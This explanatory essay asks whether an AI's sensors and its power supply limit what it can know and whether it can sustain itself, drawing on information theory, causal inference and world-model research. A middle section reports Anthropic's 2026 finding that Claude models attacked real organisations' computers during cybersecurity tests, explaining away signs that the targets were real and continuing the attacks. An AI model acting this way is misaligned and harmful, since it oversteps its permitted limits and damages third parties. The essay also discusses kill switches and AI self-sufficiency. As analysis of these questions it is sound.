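# Sensors, Power and Bodies: What Limits an AI's Knowledge and Its Ability to Sustain Itself

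## What does it mean to say that AI is limited by its sensors and its power supply?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that runs on physical machines and turns data into answers or actions. It has no contact with the world except through the data it receives, and it stops when the electricity stops. People often argue from these two facts that AI can know only a small part of the world and will always need people to keep it going. Some find this reassuring, because it seems that people control a machine if they can unplug it.

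The Roko Report, a newsletter, comes close to stating the whole argument. It denies that AI has any self-awareness beyond passing references to itself in the text it generates, likens an AI system to a comatose patient whom trained staff keep alive, and concludes that agency stays with people. In steps, the half about knowledge runs as follows:

1. An AI system learns about the world only through its inputs, meaning any data that reaches it.
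2. It cannot know anything about which those inputs carry no information.
3. Its inputs are poorer than what a human body supplies.
4. So it is aware of only a narrow part of the world.

The half about energy has the same shape:

5. AI systems run on electricity.
6. People produce that electricity and maintain the equipment.
7. AI systems cannot take this work over.
8. So AI systems cannot sustain themselves.

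Many people then add a conclusion about power in the political sense:

9. So people stay in control of AI, because they can cut off its supply.

Prominent researchers hold versions of the view that an AI's sensors limit what it can know. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, calls today's language models "wordsmiths in the dark" in a manifesto quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *Have large language models hit a wall?* Investors have taken the idea seriously too, and Fortune's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026) describes them funding Li and others who have turned to world models, which are internal representations that let a system predict how its surroundings will change.

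Step 5 is plainly true. Step 1 is nearly true, though engineers also build some assumptions into a system's design before data arrives. How much the other steps establish depends on what "input", "awareness" and "dependence" mean, and one small example can distinguish the meanings.

### A question typed to a chatbot

Suppose someone types "Will my pipes freeze tonight?" to a chatbot on a January evening. The chatbot is a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. It has usually been trained further to follow instructions. A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them.

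The model learned most of what it can draw on months earlier, in training. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and a first round of training on 33 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step of this kind of training, the network predicts the next token in a passage. A program compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. What remains of the pages about plumbing, frost and insurance claims after training is mostly a pattern in the parameters.

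The company then trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, and merged them into one. Part of that work used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and each attempt's score guides how the model is changed. So even a language model's training inputs include feedback on its own output as well as text that people wrote.

A model receives far less text in use than in training. The question about the pipes is about half a dozen tokens long, and the chatbot's operator adds standing instructions and the earlier part of the conversation. DeepSeek's model accepts up to a million tokens at once, the length of several long novels, but its first round of training used 33 million times as much. The parameters also stay fixed in ordinary use, so nothing of the conversation remains in the model afterwards unless the operator saves the text and either feeds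 it back in later or trains on it.

The two kinds of input explain what the chatbot can and cannot answer. From training, it can say that water expands as it freezes, that pipes in unheated lofts are most at risk, and that insulation helps. It has no information about tonight's temperature, the town, or whether the heating is on. Much of what people describe as an AI not knowing something is missing information of this kind, which a sensor such as a thermometer could supply.

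### How everything becomes numbers

Before the network can use the question, a program splits it into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. The network converts each number into a list of numbers, often thousands long, and computes with these lists.

The chatbot processes a photograph of the pipe in a similar way. The photograph is a grid of dots, each with a value for red, green and blue. A common method is to cut the grid into small squares and convert each square into a list of numbers in the same form as a token's. If the chatbot can query a weather service, the reply arrives as text and goes through the same steps as the question.

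A sensor is a device that turns a physical quantity such as light, sound, force or temperature into data. In a simple electronic thermometer, the electrical resistance of a component changes with the temperature. A circuit turns that resistance into a voltage, a converter turns the voltage into a whole number, and software translates the number into degrees. The software can write "−6" into the text that a language model receives, or pass the value directly to a neural network built for such readings.

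By then a measured −6 and a typed −6 may be the same tokens, and only the surrounding text can indicate whether a thermometer or a person supplied them. The common format also lets engineers attach radar, a gas detector or an infrared camera to an AI system and train it on the readings. Since AI in general therefore has no fixed set of senses, Step 3 can only be a claim about particular systems.

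Those systems fall into four broad kinds:

| System | What it takes in | What it could do about the pipes |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | Text | Give advice based on what the user reports |
| Multimodal model | Text plus other data, such as images or sound | Also examine a photograph of the pipe or the thermostat |
| Software agent | The above, plus the results of its own actions on computers | Look up the forecast, order insulation, turn up a connected thermostat |
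| Robot | Readings from sensors on its own machinery | Go into the loft, feel the pipe and wrap it |

A robot has embodiment, meaning a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses and acts. It moves using actuators, which are devices such as motors and valves that change something physical. The boundaries in the table are loose, since one model can answer text questions in one product and steer a robot in another. The agent that turns up a thermostat also operates a physical device, though it has no body.

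### Are the inputs really poorer?

How an AI's training data compares with a person's experience depends on the measure. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a calculation by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. He puts all the text on the internet at roughly 10^14 bytes, which a person would need about 400,000 years to read, and estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through sight alone. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are close to his figure for text, at about 1.3 × 10^14 bytes if each token is around four bytes.

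Counted in words, however, large language models receive more input than children do. Frank (2023) estimates that they receive ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as much language. He offers three possible explanations for how children learn from so much less. They may start with some conceptual knowledge; they may benefit from grounding, the connection between a word and the thing it stands for, which sight and touch help to supply; and they learn in conversation with people who respond. Grounding and conversation would support step 3, but conceptual knowledge that children already have would not, because it is not an input.

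Bytes are a crude measure of what can be learned from data. A child's view of a kitchen barely changes from one moment to the next, so much of that data is repetitive, while a page of a physics textbook condenses the work of many people with instruments no child has. The shortfall is clearest in touch. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a discussion between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee points to the number of touch sensors in the human hand and the exact force it takes to pick something up without crushing it. Text can describe that skill but contains none of the signals from the hand. A text-only model therefore has much broader inputs than any person in some respects and none at all in others, so "poorer" is too simple a description.

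### Having information and having experience

"Aware" can mean that a system has information about something. In that sense, a thermostat is aware of the temperature in a hallway, because its internal state changes with the temperature and that change affects what it does. It doesn't have to feel cold to be aware in this sense. "Aware" can also mean that a system has conscious experience, so that there is something it is like to be that system.

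Steps 1 to 3 concern information, so step 4 can only be about information. The Roko Report switches from one sense to the other. Its case against machine consciousness is that brains have evolved regions that represent the self and direct attention, and that artificial networks have no direct counterpart. Whether or not that claim is right, it is about how a system is built, so adding cameras would not affect it.

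Narrow inputs do not rule out experience either. A person who cannot see or hear takes in less than most people but is fully conscious. A system with no experience could still hold the information it needs to find a burst pipe or run a power station, so the argument about AI's limits needs only the sense that applies to the thermostat.

### Where the chips are and what powers them

The computers that answer the question about the pipes are almost certainly far from the person who typed it. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the most powerful AI systems run in companies' data centres, so turning off a phone does nothing to them. The phone sends the text over the internet to a building full of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and displays the reply.

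Power stations feed the grid, high-voltage lines carry the current, and transformers at substations step the voltage down before it reaches the data center. Nearly all of the energy ends up as heat, which cooling equipment has to remove. Social Europe's *Europe’s AI revolution runs on public infrastructure* lists land, transmission lines, substations, transformers and sometimes a great deal of water among AI's needs. People work at every stage of this system. According to AI Impacts, a research group, parts break throughout it and GPUs last only about five to seven years, so AI needs a supply of replacement parts as well as power.

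The electricity used to answer a single query is hard to estimate. ECFR's *Fast energy* repeats the common estimate that an AI query uses ten times as much electricity as a web search, but warns that the true figure varies widely with the model and the task. Estimates of total use are more reliable. *How to power the AI race without losing control* (2026), an opinion column in The Blaze, cites the International Energy Agency's figure that US data centres of all kinds used 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than 4% of the country's electricity. That is an average of about 21 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors.

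The sources of this power vary from place to place, and people disagree about which to use. The European Data Centre Association, which lobbies for the industry, told Giordano (2026), in *Europe must choose between AI and climate goals, data center lobby says*, that Europe should put AI ahead of its immediate climate ambitions. The sector argues that only gas-fired plants are reliable enough for now. Grid companies and governments also decide who gets connected, and new facilities in Europe's main data-centre markets wait seven to ten years on average, according to Euronews (2026).

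### Needing power and needing people

The word "depends" can mean needing a thing or needing someone to provide it. An oak depends on sunlight, which nobody provides, while a patient on a ventilator depends on oxygen and also on the staff who keep the ventilator working. The energy half of the argument uses the word sometimes in one sense and sometimes in the other.

Physics requires AI systems to use energy for as long as they compute. People provide that energy because of how the industry works today, which could change if machines took over the jobs. Step 6 describes the present and step 8 makes a claim about what is possible, so the argument depends almost entirely on step 7. The evidence supports the claim that AI cannot yet sustain itself, and step 7's defenders are more cautious than its wording. AI Impacts judges current systems "nowhere close" to self-sufficient, but grants that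 a far more capable AI could potentially learn to run its own supply chain. It argues that such an AI would first have to test its skills in ways people could notice. Cotra and Lee discuss self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machinery that could keep running and multiply without people. Lee is much more sceptical than Cotra, but still declines to say that it will never exist.

Step 9 needs a further assumption, because a provider has control only if it is able and willing to stop providing. Two writers who favour physical control think people have to work for it. In Slate's *Why I'm Not Worried About A.I. Killing Everyone* (2023), Lee noted that a rogue AI would begin with no manpower, infrastructure or natural resources, and recommended guarding power plants and factories against hacking to keep it that way. Jack Debes, in a letter to the Los Angeles Times titled *The only way to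 slow AI is to stop building power plants* (2026), expects a smarter AI to defeat any kill switch and wants construction of power plants and data centres to stop at once. If dependence guaranteed control, there would be little need for either measure. A comment on the forum post *The AI apocalypse myth* makes an uncomfortable comparison with people, who depend on animals for food and have responded by keeping them as livestock.

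### What is different about machines

Most of the steps apply to people as well. Human eyes detect only a narrow band of wavelengths, and no one can feel a radio signal. People know about X-rays and magnetic fields because instruments convert them into something visible or audible, much as a thermometer converts temperature into a number that a language model can use. A human body runs on about 100 watts, all of it from food, and few city dwellers could grow their own. If limited senses and reliance on outside energy proved that an AI's awareness is narrow and its dependence permanent, they would prove the same about humans.

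So the argument has to rest on differences between people and AI systems. A person spends years moving through, touching and changing the world they talk about, and keeps learning from the results. A language model gets most of its knowledge from records that people made, and its parameters stay fixed after training. People also supply their own energy and care, since the farmers and doctors they depend on are human, their bodies heal, and they raise the next generation of farmers and doctors. AI systems depend on human engineers to keep data centres running, and a worn-out chip doesn't repair itself or produce a replacement.

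## Can a system know more than its inputs tell it?

No amount of thinking about a thermometer reading makes the thermometer more accurate. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, turns this into an exact limit on anything that computes, whether a brain or a chip. Let W be the fact about the world that matters, such as whether a door is open. Let X be the reading a system receives, and let Y be whatever the system computes from X alone. Then

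I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X)

In words, the result of a calculation carries at most as much information about the world as the reading that went into it.

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about W is H(W) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), where p(w) is the probability of state w and the sum covers all possible states. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin before it lands. If H(W|X) is the average uncertainty about W that remains after the reading, then I(W;X) = H(W) − H(W|X). A reading unrelated to the door doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so its mutual information with the door is zero.

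The proof is short. There are two ways to add up the information that X and Y jointly carry about W:

I(W;X) + I(W;Y|X) = I(W;Y) + I(W;X|Y)

The term I(W;Y|X) is the information Y adds about W for someone who already has X. It is zero because Y is computed from X alone. I(W;X|Y) cannot be negative, because mutual information never is. So I(W;Y) cannot exceed I(W;X).

### A sensor that is right nine times in ten

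Suppose a sensor reports whether a door is open or closed, and is right 90% of the time. Before any reading, both states are equally likely, so the uncertainty is one bit. After a reading of "open", the probability that the door is open is 90%, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. One reading therefore gives about 0.53 bits of information about the door.

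A second reading helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. The two readings agree 82% of the time, and when they agree they are right almost 99% of the time. In the other 18% of cases they disagree, and the system is back to even odds. On average the pair carries 0.74 bits, 0.21 more than the first reading alone.

The gain is much smaller if the readings share a fault. Suppose 8% of these sensors left the factory with crossed wires, so that they report every open door as closed and every closed door as open. Random noise also flips one reading in forty. A single reading is still right about 90% of the time, but repeating it now does little:

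| Readings from the sensor | Bits about the door, independent errors | Bits about the door, possible crossed wires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

If the errors are independent, the total approaches the full bit as the system takes more readings. If the wires may be crossed, the total levels off at 0.60 bits, because repetition averages out the noise but doesn't correct the wiring. Similarly, if a thousand web pages copy one mistaken news report, a language model trained on all of them has little more than one independent source.

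Three independent readings also illustrate the theorem. A system that keeps only the majority verdict is right 97.2% of the time, but the verdict carries 0.82 bits, compared with 0.86 for the three readings. The system loses the information about whether the readings were unanimous, which makes the verdict almost certainly right, or split, which makes it right only 90% of the time.

### What the theorem leaves open

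The common argument about AI's limits relies on the claim that a system cannot know anything about which its inputs carry no information. This claim is a loose version of the theorem, and it is sound. People misapply it when they consider only the system's current input.

A chatbot can turn a thermometer reading of −6 into a warning about burst pipes because its answer also depends on its parameters, which carry information from training. The limit for such a system is I(W; X, parameters), which can be far larger than I(W; X), the limit from the input alone. Two inputs can also settle a question together even when neither carries any information about it alone. For example, if an installer tossed a fair coin to decide which way round to wire a perfect door sensor, someone would need both the sensor's reading and the result of the toss to know whether the door is open.

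The theorem also doesn't limit how much a system can discover by reasoning about the data it already has. The number 8,633 determines its two prime factors, so in the theorem's sense anyone who has seen the number already has that information, though most people would need time to work out that the factors are 89 and 97. Mutual information includes everything a reading implies, however much work it takes to extract, so better reasoning can get a great deal out of data that looked uninformative.

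How much is a great deal? The theorem gives no general figure, and the best-known argument about it concerns an apple.

### Could a webcam reveal the laws of gravity?

In *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with a moral by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, stars begin to brighten and dim one at a time, about one a second, in a binary code. Humanity receives about 4.2 million bits before the stars stop, less than a fifth of the data in one uncompressed webcam picture. Nobody explains the code, but the sequence starts to roughly repeat itself after 16,384 bits, or 512 groups of 32, and people use regularities like this to work out that the message is a grid. Two more grids arrive at ten-year intervals, and physicists infer a five-dimensional space and much of the physics of the objects in it.

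Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He says the theory might not be its leading hypothesis, but would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

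He accepts some limits. One more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit that has no correlation with a quantity gives no information about it. But he objects when people assume that a limit must be low because it exists. A supernova's energy is also limited, he points out, but a fireproof suit would not protect anyone from it. His own standard is Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, gives simpler ones more weight, and revises the weights as data arrives. It needs infinite computing power, so it is an upper limit that no real machine can reach.

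The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that intelligence cannot make up for evidence that is missing from the frames. The dispute depends partly on what Yudkowsky meant. He may have meant only that the AI would invent the equations, as mathematicians invent geometries with dozens of dimensions. That is quite plausible, but the AI could do it without the webcam. Or he may have meant that the frames would make Newton's gravity a leading explanation and give Einstein's a respectable probability. titotal chooses the second reading, because Yudkowsky talks about which hypothesis is dominant, and argues that the claim is wrong.

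titotal grants a lot at the start. Even one picture rules out a huge number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the markings near its middle shift more than those near its edge, some disappear on one side, and new ones appear on the other. A solid object turning in three dimensions explains all of that. A third frame can show that the apple is speeding up. After that the returns fall quickly, because frame 2,001 contains almost nothing that the first 2,000 did not. This is the trouble with counting raw bits. An uncompressed webcam frame of 1,280 by 720 dots takes up about 22 million of them, but most are predictable from their neighbours or from the frame before, and many of the rest have no bearing on gravity.

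#### What else would make an apple fall?

The frames show an apple accelerating downwards. titotal lists several explanations that have nothing to do with masses attracting each other:

- The camera is on a spaceship that is accelerating steadily.
- The ground exerts the same constant force on every object.
- Objects have some unseen property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground.
- Things naturally speed up unless something stops them.

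Newton's explanation also fits, but it requires an object outside the picture that is about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in it, with its centre millions of times farther away than anything in view. Two apples falling side by side even look like mild evidence against Newton, since they show no sign of moving towards each other.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, makes the difficulty precise. For two hypotheses A and B and data X,

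P(A|X) / P(B|X) = [P(X|A) / P(X|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The left side is the odds after seeing the data, and the last term is the odds before. The middle term compares how well the two hypotheses predicted the data. If they predicted it equally well, that term is 1 and the odds stay the same, even for a superintelligence that does the calculation perfectly.

Could it detect the pull between the apples themselves? titotal works this out for two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, and gets the acceleration wrong, though the mistake does not rescue the webcam. Newton's law gives the force as

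F = Gm₁m₂/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing the force by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². titotal's figure is 2 × 10⁻¹², more than ten times too small, apparently because the post uses the force as the acceleration. The error also affects the post's other figures. In ten seconds each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres, which is thirteen times the width of a hydrogen atom, while titotal gives a distance of one width. Alone in empty space, the apples would meet after about 30 hours instead of five days.

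A webcam can't detect any of this. If the picture is a metre across, each pixel covers about 0.8 millimetres, roughly 600,000 times the distance the apple has moved. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the pull of the other apple. Averaging over a vast number of videos might not help either, because two apples close together change the airflow around them and the air may push them together in every video. That would be a consistent error, like the one from the crossed wires. Henry Cavendish needed a purpose-built apparatus, with lead balls of about 160 kg and screening from draughts, to measure the pull between objects of this size.

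Evidence about how gravity varies with distance is just as hard to find. An apple that falls one metre ends up slightly closer to the centre of the Earth, so the pull on it grows by about three parts in ten million. That changes its position by less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Choosing between Newton and Einstein is harder still, because near the Earth's surface relativity corrects the strength of gravity by less than one part in a billion. Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century, or about a hundredth of a degree, more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38, an early estimate). Astronomers needed precise telescope observations over a very long period to establish this.

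#### The best defences

Some commenters on titotal's post defended Yudkowsky by arguing that Newton's theory shouldn't be the default. If both theories fit the frames, they said, the choice has to rest on simplicity, and general relativity is compact for anyone who knows curved geometry as well as people know flat geometry. Simulating it takes far more code, but that reflects the difficulty of calculating with the law rather than the complexity of the law itself. titotal replied that Einstein's theory looks natural only to someone who already knows, as Einstein did, about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, neither of which can be learned from three frames of an apple.

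Others thought the AI should study the light and ignore the apple's fall. Shadows, drops of water on the apple and coloured fringes from the lens all depend on optics, and the AI might get from optics to electromagnetism and then to relativity. This is a better route than gravity because the relevant effects are at least large enough to show in the picture. But an ordinary camera reduces all the light at each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue, and the AI would not know which wavelengths the camera's filters let through.

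A more ambitious defence is that a world of purely Newtonian physics might not support chemistry, fruit, or people who build cameras, so the mere presence of an apple in the picture could be evidence for richer laws. titotal had prepared a counterexample to this argument. The post's two pictures, of an apple and some grass, were both computer graphics, and the software that made them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. The commenters fairly replied that somebody made those graphics and presumably lived in a world with real apples. But this reply depends on the AI reasoning about why anyone would show it such a picture, and hardly uses the apple's fall.

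Another argument was that a few camera frames could in principle contain enough data to pick out the basic laws of physics, since the frames take up megabytes and the laws might fit into a kilobyte. But the laws alone do not predict a picture. A hypothesis also has to specify a planet, the biology of a tree, a camera, and a rule for turning light into numbers, which together take far more description than the laws do. A procedure that prefers the simplest complete explanation could easily settle on the wrong physics with a simpler account of the camera.

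On the stronger reading of Yudkowsky's sentence, titotal is right, and one of the more capable defenders declined to stand by the three-frame claim. Yudkowsky's general point still holds. People extract far less from their data than they could, and a system with more frames, a telescope or a physics textbook could infer far more than one with only three frames. titotal agrees that no real AI would have as little data as the one in the example.

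### Simulation or reality?

A computer-animated apple can produce the same video frames as an apple in an orchard. Let S stand for whether a system is in a simulation or the real world, and X for its input. If each possible input has the same probability in both, the mutual information I(S;X) is zero. By the data-processing inequality, anything the system works out from X also contains no information about S, so the system can only keep the odds it started with. People could not detect a perfect simulation of their own lives either.

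Actual simulations are imperfect, so there is usually some evidence of whether a system is in one. What a system does with that evidence became a practical question in July 2026, when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that some of them had broken into the computers of real organisations during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company regularly measures how well its models can attack computer systems by giving them a fictional target and a hidden piece of information to retrieve. The instructions in these tests stated that everything was a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving three different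 models and three organisations.

The models' written reasoning differed on whether the systems they had reached were real. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs, its reasoning eventually recognised that the company's systems were real, but in two it then argued that the company must be part of the exercise. The model did not stop in any of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if this were the real internet, then dismissed that possibility. It cited security certificates that it did not recognise, although they were genuine, and took the date on the machines, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. The third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, treated the systems it reached as simulated for most of its run. It stopped after noticing that one of them belonged to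 an account unconnected to the exercise.

In July, Anthropic thought the mistake was arguably reasonable. Test builders often include realistic details, so a realistic target is weak evidence that the target is real. Such details are almost as likely in a good simulation as on the real internet, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1.

Anthropic changed its view as it investigated further. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it suspected that the models had interpreted the evidence so as to keep believing what they had been told. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, concludes more firmly that there was considerable evidence that the internet was real and that the models' reasoning was biased against that conclusion. The research model, for instance, spent a long time testing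 whether the internet was real. Most of the results suggested that it was, but the model decided it was on a replica of the entire internet. The company also regretted having relied so heavily in July on what the models said they believed.

An experiment with Mythos 5 supports the charge of bias. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual outputs it had received during the incident, without the rest of the history. These copies were much more likely to recognize that the outputs came from a real system. So the inputs did contain the information, and the same model could extract it when it wasn't biased by a long run of earlier reasoning.

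Suppose a system starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, because its instructions say it is in one, and then sees three signs that are each ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the signs are independent, the odds should become about 10 to 1 in favour of the real internet. A system that dismisses every sign as staging will stay at 99 to 1 however many it sees. Some discounting is reasonable, because a builder who fakes one detail well will probably fake others, and the signs then share a cause, as the door sensor's readings did. But dismissing them all would mean assuming a replica of the whole internet, which is a very large assumption.

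A false belief may not fully explain what Mythos 5 did, either. When Anthropic's researchers reran the model from midway through the incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. Several times during the incident, it had noted in its reasoning that the next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it carried on in most reruns.

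Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its July search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, whose reasoning hardly ever included the possibility of an unrelated victim. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, Anthropic later questioned the model about the system it had attacked. The model described the system as a target made for the test in 79% of its answers, and in the rest it accepted that the system was real but assumed the test included it.

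The same ambiguity makes test results harder to interpret. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a true simulation and ran newer models in it. The newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because that statement was correct, Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real internet. It has also asked outside testers to word limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". A model can follow the instruction without working out whether the internet it sees is real.

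## What can be learned only by acting on the world?

Even an unlimited supply of perfect readings can leave cause and effect undecided. Suppose that whenever anyone looks at a motorised switch and a lamp, they are either both on or both off, each half the time. Let X be the state of the switch and Y the state of the lamp, with 1 for on and 0 for off. At least two causal models fit:

- **Model A:** the switch powers the lamp, so X causes Y.
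- **Model B:** a hidden timer turns both on and off, and the switch has no effect on the lamp.

Models A and B predict exactly the same readings, so by Bayes' rule even a million readings would not change the odds between them.

An intervention can distinguish model A from model B. To intervene is to set a quantity from outside and watch what follows, rather than observe the value it happens to take. If someone turns the switch on by hand at a random moment, the lamp is certain to be on in model A but is on only half the time in model B. In symbols, P(Y=1 | X=1) is 1 in both models, while P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 1 in A and ½ in B, where "do" marks a value that somebody set. Each trial in which the lamp is on doubles the odds in favour of A, so ten in a row raise them from even to 1,024 to 1. A single trial in which the lamp stays dark rules A out.

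### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates them with an invented example of a drug and a disease. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to the disease. The drug saves all of them but kills everyone else who takes it. Doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant people have.

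| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How many patients who took the drug survived? | 74%, against 32% of those who did not take it |
| Doing | How many would survive if everyone had to take it? | 25%, against 40% if nobody took it |
| Imagining | How many untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken it? | About 2% |

The drug looks excellent in the records because the doctors gave it mainly to people it would help. A trial that assigned it at random would show that it does more harm than good on average. It is even harder to learn whether patients who died untreated would have survived with the drug, since nobody can go back and treat them.

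Bareinboim and colleagues prove that these gaps between levels are normal. Their causal hierarchy theorem covers models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values, and no causal loops. For almost all such models, complete information at one level leaves some question at a higher level unanswered. "Almost all" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between seeing and doing there are no exceptions, because for every model there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. More data of the same kind or more computing power does not close these gaps.

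*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), by Ibeling and Icard, who also co-wrote the chapter, reaches a similar result by another route. It shows that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning one that is negligibly small in a topological sense.

The words "without assumptions" matter because anyone who already knows that there is no hidden timer, and that lamps do not move switches, can conclude from observation alone that model A is right. Bareinboim and colleagues say that their theorem does not make causal inference impossible, and much of their chapter explains how to combine partial knowledge of a system with observations to predict the effect of an intervention. But that partial knowledge has to come from a source other than those observations.

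### Learning from other people's experiments

Pearl has argued that machine-learning systems trained on observed data cannot get beyond the level of seeing, whatever their training objective. If that were right, it would seriously limit language models, which learn mostly by predicting text.

The main reply is that the text itself describes interventions. If a web page reports that someone turned the switch on by hand ten times and the lamp came on every time, its readers have the evidence for model A without touching the switch. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper. The same is true for a language model trained on it.

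A reader can learn the results of past experiments in this way, but answering a new question requires a new experiment. Lampinen and colleagues therefore tested whether a system could also learn how to experiment by watching. They built a simple world of five variables, A to E, and changed the causal links between them in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn to see what happened, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. A neural network learned to imitate records of the expert's actions and did no experiments of its own during training.

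In all the training records, D had no influence on E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in worlds where the strongest influence on E ran through D. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched any of four shortcuts, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. So the network had not simply memorised which variables affect which. In a harder version with ten variables, five of which mattered in each episode, it also experimented correctly on combinations it had never seen anyone test.

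Lampinen and colleagues then tested a language model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. The task was a game in which the player must work out whether colour, shape or texture determines the reward. The model saw four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever mattered. It could then apply the method to the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

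These worlds were tiny, and the researchers chose the language model's examples by how well they worked on the two familiar features. They also don't claim that watching is as good as acting. The network still had to intervene during the test to find out how each new world worked. It had passively learned a method for doing this, which the theorem does not rule out.

### What a successful agent must know

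Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two results on whether an AI system that does well in many situations must have learned how its surroundings work, or could do just as well with a large collection of habits.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider systems that cope with changes to their environment. The switch and lamp illustrate the idea behind their proof. Suppose an AI that can see neither of them must choose between 60 pence for certain and a pound if the lamp is on. Someone sets the switch to on with probability q, and otherwise to off, and tells the AI q. In model A, the best policy is to gamble once q exceeds 0.6. In model B, the lamp is on half the time whatever q is, so the AI should always take the 60 pence. Anyone can therefore tell which model is true by varying q and checking whether a well-performing AI changes its choice.

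Richens and Everitt prove a more general result. If an agent makes the best possible decision after every intervention in a very large set, then for almost all decision problems of the type they study, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the complete causal model of everything that affects its reward. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best, the reconstruction is approximate, and the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The proof assumes that the agent makes a single decision, that this decision does not change the environment, and that the best decision depends on what the environment is like. The result therefore applies more closely to a system that diagnoses faults than to one that repairs them.

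A later paper does cover agents whose actions change things. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, a paper also known as *General agents need world models*, study an agent that pursues long sequences of goals. They assume that:

- the environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the agent always sees the full state and has at least two actions;
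- the probability of each outcome of an action never changes;
- for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. The researchers prove that an estimate P̂ can be worked out from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

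The method is to offer the agent pairs of incompatible goals and infer from its choices which goal it is more likely to achieve. For an outcome with a probability of one half and an agent that achieves 90% of the best possible success rate, the error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle 50-step goals, and about 0.03 if it can handle 500-step goals. Competence over long sequences therefore requires an accurate model. The paper also proves that an agent that cares only about the next step need not have one.

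Real systems rarely meet such strict conditions, so the researchers tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee was of no use for them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), claims to remove the requirement that the agent sees its whole environment.

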